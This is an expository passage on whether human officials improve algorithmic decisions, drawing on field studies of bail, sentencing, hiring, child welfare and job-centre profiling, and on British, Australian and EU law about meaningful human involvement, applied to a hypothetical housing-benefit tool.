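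A fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so workers sometimes saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores afterwards. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

Workers investigated 66 per cent of all reports with the mandatory label, but 57 per cent of those that had received it by mistake. The difference was larger when the tool underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. Social workers' later visits to the families supported these choices. More than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores were accepted for services, compared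 with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases in that range.

The hotline workers had real authority, and they used the tool. Before its introduction they investigated 58 per cent of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent of the reports that qualified. They could correct for the fault without knowing about it, because they listened to the caller and looked at the original records, which still contained the right information.

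In this study, "wrong" means only that the displayed score differed from the one the model would have produced with correct data, and even the correct score could be a poor guide to a child's safety. The workers also investigated most of the reports that the tool had mislabelled as mandatory. The study is retrospective and the events were unplanned, so it can't show why the workers did as well as they did. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could see the original data and had learned the job before the tool arrived, but leave open whether newer staff would do as well. An official who sees only a two-page summary of the tenant's file, or who learned the benefit rules from finished recommendations, lacks one of these advantages.

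### Time, information and the cost of disagreeing

Bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States had much less information. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing usually took less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail, and the judge typically asked no questions.

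The report contained an algorithm's risk scores, its recommendation to release or detain, and some details that the algorithm didn't use, such as a description of the charges. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They did so in 18 per cent of cases, rejecting 54 per cent of recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of recommendations to release. These judges had plenty of real authority, but little more information than the algorithm used.

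Pressure on the decision-maker can also discourage overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the extra compliance did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions. In the housing office, a drop in overrides might mean only that a manager had started asking officials to justify them.

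### Who chose the options

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. According to GISWatch, frontline staff interviewed each person with the help of a computer, each entry received a score from 0 to 8, and an algorithm calculated the profile from the total. The interview used fixed answers, and the Berlin research institute HIIG reports that there were 22 for the question about the main obstacle to returning to work. An obstacle that was not on the list could not be counted as the main one, even if the person explained it clearly.

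HIIG also reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile. Clerks who rarely changed profiles therefore did not necessarily agree with them. In the government's own evaluation, cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 per cent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Much of the authority lay with the people who wrote the questions, the scores and the rules for changing a profile. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces the "backstage decision-making" that went into the algorithm.

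Changing the options a tool can recommend can change outcomes, even when people keep the same formal authority to override it. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised American immigration officers whether to detain or release people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release and began recommending detention much more often. Officers could still override it, but they became only slightly more likely to do so, and their supervisors offset this small increase by overruling more of their decisions to release.

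The housing software could have a similar effect without recommending anything harsh. If an update removed "postpone the deductions" from the menu, an official could still type it into a letter, but fewer officials would probably think of it. The override rate might not change, because each official would be accepting one of the remaining options.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

Even someone with real authority may use it badly. Angelova and colleagues tested this by comparing each bail judge with the algorithm. They measured misconduct by defendants, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

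A simple comparison would be unfair in two ways. A lenient judge releases more risky people, so more of them will misbehave even if she is good at judging risk. And nobody can observe how defendants in jail would have behaved if a judge had released them. The researchers dealt with these problems as follows:

1. For a judge who releases, say, 80 per cent of defendants, they found the risk score below which the algorithm would also release 80 per cent.
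2. They estimated how many people below that score would commit misconduct if judges released all of them. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the results of judges who released nearly everyone in this group to estimate the rest.
3. They compared this estimate with the misconduct rate among the people the judge actually released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 per cent beat it. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

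The better judges overrode the algorithm no more often than the others, but they seem to have made better use of facts it ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people. An official who has just dealt with a fraudulent claim might be similarly hard on the next tenant.

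Managers who override hiring tests also do badly on average. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore it. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about a quarter longer, which matters because half the workers in these jobs leave within 99 days.

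The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while a better-rated one from the same pool was not hired. Across 91,319 hires, the 445 managers made on average 22 per cent of the possible exceptions. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher, about 10 percentage points, hired people who stayed in the job for 6 to 7 per cent less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test didn't capture, we would expect those people to stay longer.

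Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where the green applicants had turned the job down. The result held when they looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this explanation was less likely. The study compares managers with one another, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. The researchers warn that a manager's judgment may be more useful in complex jobs.

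Sentencing in Virginia is harder to assess, because judges may have had a different goal from the tool's designers. In the early 2000s the state's courts began using risk scores to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just on either side of the score that triggered a recommendation to divert. Those who received the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders for whom the tool recommended diversion.

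Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending. One reason is that the tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the tool arrived, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. In the version of their paper published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old could defend many overrides that someone looking only at reoffending would count as mistakes.

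All these field studies concern statistical tools that predate today's language models and produced a score, a category or a short recommendation without supporting arguments. A language model can give an official fluent reasons for its recommendation, which might dissuade her from a justified override or help her spot an error. There is much less field evidence on these effects. Nevada's unemployment appeals would be a good place to collect some, especially if referees sometimes recorded their own view before seeing the recommendation.

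### People and AI against the better of the two

Laboratory experiments cover a wider range of tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

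People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in the housing office. So, on average, letting people make the final decision did not combine their strengths with the machine's.

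The results behind the average differ widely. The combination did better than either people or the AI alone when people were the better of the two (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
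|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust themselves. People who are bad at it reject the AI's correct answers too often. This agrees with the delegation experiments by Fügener and colleagues, in which people didn't know which cases to hand over.

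Combinations also did worse than the better partner in tasks that required choosing between fixed options (−0.27). In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or image, the estimate was positive (0.19) but could be due to chance. Drafting a letter to the tenant may therefore suit joint work better than choosing between recovery and a waiver.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined experiments with generative AI, hardly any of which were in their earlier analysis. Across 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap, so we can't conclude that working together has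 become less effective.

AI agents did the searching, reading and calculating for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses also set a demanding standard, because they identify the better partner after the experiment, whereas a housing office has to know beforehand whether the official or the software will do better. If the city must keep a person in the decision, the comparison with people working alone may be more useful.

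### Dividing cases or sharing them

People and AI can divide work in two ways. They can share each case, so that, for example, the software adds up the payslips and an official judges the hardship. They can also split the caseload, so that each handles whole cases.

The evidence on splitting a case into parts is encouraging but weak. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts to the person and the machine in advance. Their combined result was positive (0.22), with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results than people achieved alone, and with better results than the better of person or machine working alone. These experiments may have differed from the others in other ways, though, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled tests.

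A 2023 study of professional radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues concluded that assigning a whole case to either the radiologist or the AI can be better than having them share it. According to a summary by Angelova and colleagues, seeing an AI system's predictions did not make radiologists more likely on average to decide correctly unless the radiologists also had contextual information.

The earlier example of 100 overpayments, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. The official is right in 90 per cent of the 50 overtime files and 60 per cent of the 50 self-employment files, and the software is right in 80 per cent of both. Suppose that seeing the software's answers raises her to 92 per cent in the overtime files, by helping her catch a few slips, but to only 72 per cent in the self-employment files, because she rejects some answers that were right.

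| Arrangement | Overtime files correct | Self-employment files correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the software's answer on every file | 46 | 36 | 82 |
| She decides overtime alone, the software decides self-employment | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| She sees its answer on overtime, the software decides self-employment | 46 | 40 | 86 |

When she and the software share every file, they do better than her 75 alone or the software's 80, but worse than when the files are divided between them. The best arrangement lets her make the final decision only on files she judges better than the software does.

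The city can work this out for recoverability but not for hardship. The division also has a drawback that doesn't appear in the totals. Nobody reads the self-employment files, so nobody will notice a doctor's letter in one of them. Whether the law would let the software decide those files alone is a separate question.

### What the studies could not measure

A defender of discretion can accept all these results, because accuracy is only one reason to let officials override the machine. We may also want someone who can show mercy, treat people fairly and explain the decision to the person it affects. The table shows whether the outcomes measured in the studies could reflect any of these aims.

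| Study | Outcome | Mercy | Fairness between groups | Explanation to the person affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Missed court dates and new arrests | Only as error | Partly, by race and other groups | No |
| Sentencing | Incarceration, sentence length, reoffending | Partly, as leniency to the young | Yes, by age and race | No |
| Hiring | Time in the job, output per hour | No | No | No |
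| Child welfare | Reports investigated, services provided | No | Partly, by race and neighbourhood poverty | No |
| Polish job centres | Staff opinions, complaints | No | Partly, by who got which profile | Only through complaints |
| Pooled experiments | Performance on a task | No | No | No |

The bail entry for mercy needs a qualification. The method compares a judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, so she isn't penalised for releasing more people. But if she releases a risky defendant out of compassion and he misses his court date, her measured skill falls. This approach fits the law in that city, which allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The hardship rule, by contrast, exists partly out of compassion for families in difficulty.

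Officials may exercise mercy badly, even if mercy is a reason to give them discretion. In the Virginia courts where the risk scores had most influence, racial disparities grew, partly because judges used their discretion more leniently for white defendants with high scores than for Black defendants with the same scores. A right to override also doesn't guarantee an explanation. The bail judges had that right, but defendants still got a hearing of under five minutes before a judge who had already decided.

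The housing office would therefore need to measure these things directly. Suppose the daughter's asthma leads the official to override a recommendation to recover the money, and a year later it turns out that the tenant could have afforded the deductions. Her decision would look like a £1,170 mistake if the city counted only the money recovered. If she recorded her reason, the city could check whether other families with a sick child got the same treatment. It could also ring a sample of tenants after their letters arrive and ask them why the city decided as it did.

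## What the law requires of the human in the decision

The override studies measured how well people decide. If the tenant went to court, the judge would ask the narrower question of whether the official who could waive his debt had really exercised that discretion. Judges have developed tests for this over decades, and newer laws on data protection and AI add their own. British rules would apply in the tenant's city, and EU rules if the housing office were in Lyon or Dublin.

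### Giving a power away and closing one's mind

Under judge-made common law, an official may not hand a discretionary power to someone else unless the law allows it. She also may not "fetter" her discretion by committing in advance to a policy so rigid that she stops considering individual cases.

A council can authorise its officials to decide in its name, but an official can still give that power away in practice, even if she signs every decision herself. In the 1970 English case *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, a company wanted to dig for gravel on farmland. The housing minister refused because his policy was to do so whenever the agriculture minister objected. The judge quashed the refusal because the policy had in effect left the decision to the agriculture minister, who had no power to make it. An official who refuses every waiver that the software doesn't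 recommend is open to the same challenge.

The leading case on rigid policies is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). The ministry had discretion to pay grants towards new industrial equipment, and it had made a rule against paying for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted the rule. Lord Reid explained that a large authority with many similar applications will almost certainly develop a policy precise enough to be called a rule. The authority may apply the rule if it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say", though it needn't hold an oral hearing. The ministry's officials had met this requirement by carefully considering the company's arguments.

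By this standard, an official who has followed all 100 recommendations hasn't necessarily broken the law. The finance department's weight of 1.5 might also be a lawful policy. The test is whether the doctor's letter could have changed the decision. If the software omits the letter from its summary and the official reads only the summary, the city will struggle to show that anyone with the power to waive the debt listened to the tenant.

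Rigidity is less of a problem with a language model than with an older program, because the model can take the letter into account. But the more of the weighing the model does, the stronger the argument that the official has given her power away.

### A letter without a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether a computer-generated letter was a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest, under a law providing that it "may" do so. An officer in Hobart typed some details into a template, and the software produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich's bank lent him money because of the letter, and he paid on time.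 In 2016 the tax office decided to waive only part of the interest.

As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power in the first letter and so could not decide again. He lost two to one. The majority agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant his payment would settle everything. But they held that a decision to waive the interest required someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare. According to The Tax Institute (2018), Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

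Justice Kerr, who dissented, doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials came to rely more on automated systems. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether people outside the agency would understand the letter as a decision. Otherwise, he argued, an agency could disown a letter by saying its officer had meant something else. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking.

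Unlike the officer in Hobart, the official in the housing office knows what the letter will say when she clicks "accept", and she means to send it. The majority's reasoning leaves open whether accepting an outcome without considering the file counts as reaching a conclusion. If it doesn't, the city could withdraw a waiver she had signed without considering the file, and a tenant refused in the same way could say that nobody had decided his request yet. On Kerr's view both letters would be decisions, so the tenant with the waiver could rely on it, and the tenant who was refused would have to challenge the refusal as badly made.

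Kerr's approach seems fairer to people outside the office, who can read a letter but can't know what its sender was thinking. The majority's approach can let a public body benefit from its own carelessness, since it can more easily withdraw a letter if its officer paid no attention. But an Australian judgment doesn't bind British courts. Kerr also pointed out that some Australian statutes let a computer program's decision stand as an agency's own. The invented hardship rule has no such clause and gives the power to an official.

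### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

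An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

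The court held that the score itself was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also worried that people would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The woman could not then demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

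Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the score counts as a decision because of what banks were found to do in practice. A city would therefore have to look at how its officials use the software's recommendations. Suppose the software recommends recovery in 70 files and a waiver in 30. Officials follow 69 of the recommendations to recover and 15 of those to waive. A tenant for whom the software recommends recovery almost always has to pay, even though officials appear to exercise independent judgment by departing from the software in 16 of the 100 files. For that tenant, the recommendation plays much the same role as a low credit score.

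The comparison is imperfect because the court stressed that its case involved three parties. Here the city both runs the software and makes the decision, so it can't say that the explanation is someone else's responsibility. The judgment also doesn't settle what happens when an official reads every file carefully and usually agrees with the software. Regulators have nonetheless seen its relevance beyond credit. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, that city's data protection commissioner likened AI systems that prepare decisions to credit agencies.

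Britain has since replaced its version of Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the EU article to state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. That proposal may have become law by now, so the current text is worth checking.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The new rules, which have applied since 5 February 2026, define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

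The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data protection regulator, set out what this means in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The table applies the guidance's five criteria to an official who has a two-page summary and five minutes per file.

| What the reviewer should do or have | The official with a summary |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where she can affect it | Yes, if she sees it before the letter goes out |
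| Be able to influence the outcome | Yes, because she can reject the recommendation |
| Have the discretion and authority to change it | Formally yes, but doubtful if her manager reverses most of her overrides |
| Understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Only if someone has told her about the weight of 1.5 and the system's typical errors |
| Take the relevant data and factors into account | No, if the summary omits the doctor's letter |

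Under the draft, a person should apply these criteria to every decision, and the organisation should record how that person was involved. Spot checks aren't enough. If the official decided one file in ten before seeing the recommendation and signed the other nine unread, those nine decisions would still be solely automated. Designing the software or typing in the tenant's data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either.

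The ICO had taken a similar view before the new Act. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers also needed to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system.

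If the official's involvement isn't meaningful, the doctor's letter creates a further problem for the city because it contains health data, which is special category data. To base a solely automated decision even partly on such data, the city would need explicit consent, or would have to show that the law requires or authorises the decision and that there is a substantial public interest. It could avoid this restriction by making the software ignore the letter, but then it would disregard one of the tenant's strongest reasons and risk breaking the rule in *British Oxygen*.

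The new rules also affect the plan to let the software alone decide whether overpayments to self-employed tenants are recoverable. Data protection law might allow this for files without health data or other special category data, if the city had a lawful basis and provided the safeguards. But the city would also need authority under benefits law to leave the decision to software, because permission to process data automatically doesn't transfer an official's power to a machine.

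The guidance isn't final. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and a statutory code that courts must take into account isn't expected to take effect until 2027. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as DCMS announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In its online advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the Commission still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

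### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so the article would very probably cover the housing software in an EU city. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and assessing whether a tenant can afford £15 a week probably counts as profiling.

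Article 14 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the authority that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An official who may reject any recommendation but has never learned what the software tends to miss would therefore not meet the standard in Article 14.

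Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This applies particularly when a system gives recommendations to people who make decisions. The requirement is modest, since a city could warn every official about automation bias and still find that most of them sign recommendations unread. The rewards and feedback that helped people in Shaw and Nave's experiments go well beyond a warning. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it doesn't require this for decisions about benefits.

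These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Does requiring a human help?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms in government. His criticism runs roughly as follows:

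- Premise: these policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
- Premise: the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect, such as noticing errors and overriding only bad recommendations.
- Conclusion: the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable without making the resulting decisions safe.

Green adds that such policies shift responsibility to front-line staff from the agencies and vendors that chose the algorithm. If the software misreads hundreds of payslips, the city can blame the officials who signed the letters, even though they had only five minutes for each file.

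The bail study supports his second premise, but the child-welfare workers, who could see the original records, corrected many wrong scores. So the premise is too strong as a claim about people in general, but it fits offices that give their staff little time or information. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the ICO spoke to over 30 British employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without the safeguard of effective human oversight.

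It is harder to show that oversight duties make poor systems acceptable, because that would require evidence that agencies adopted systems they would have rejected without the promise of human review. Green's remedy is useful even without that evidence. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before it starts using the algorithm. The city could show whether its oversight works by publishing how many planted errors its officials caught. If they caught very few, it should not present their signatures as protection for tenants.

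Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. The duty makes someone answerable for the decision and gives the affected person someone to argue with. Pintarich relied on a letter bearing a Deputy Commissioner's name, but the tax office could say that nobody had made the decision stated in it. If an identifiable official must decide, the tenant can ask for the official's reasons and contest them.

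This reply doesn't justify every human signature. An official who hasn't read the file can't answer the tenant's questions, and one who can't change the outcome has no reason to listen to his answers. In either case, making her answerable would mainly give the city someone to blame. The reply supports a duty to explain and reconsider decisions at least as much as a duty to approve them beforehand.

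British data protection law separates these duties awkwardly. A tenant gets its safeguards for automated decisions only if no person was meaningfully involved. These include information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a right to contest the outcome. If an official reviews the tenant's file properly and still refuses, the tenant loses these rights, and the hardship decision has no ordinary appeal. By contrast, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, even if a person made the decision. A British city could choose to do something similar by sending the tenant the official's reasons and contact details before the deductions start.
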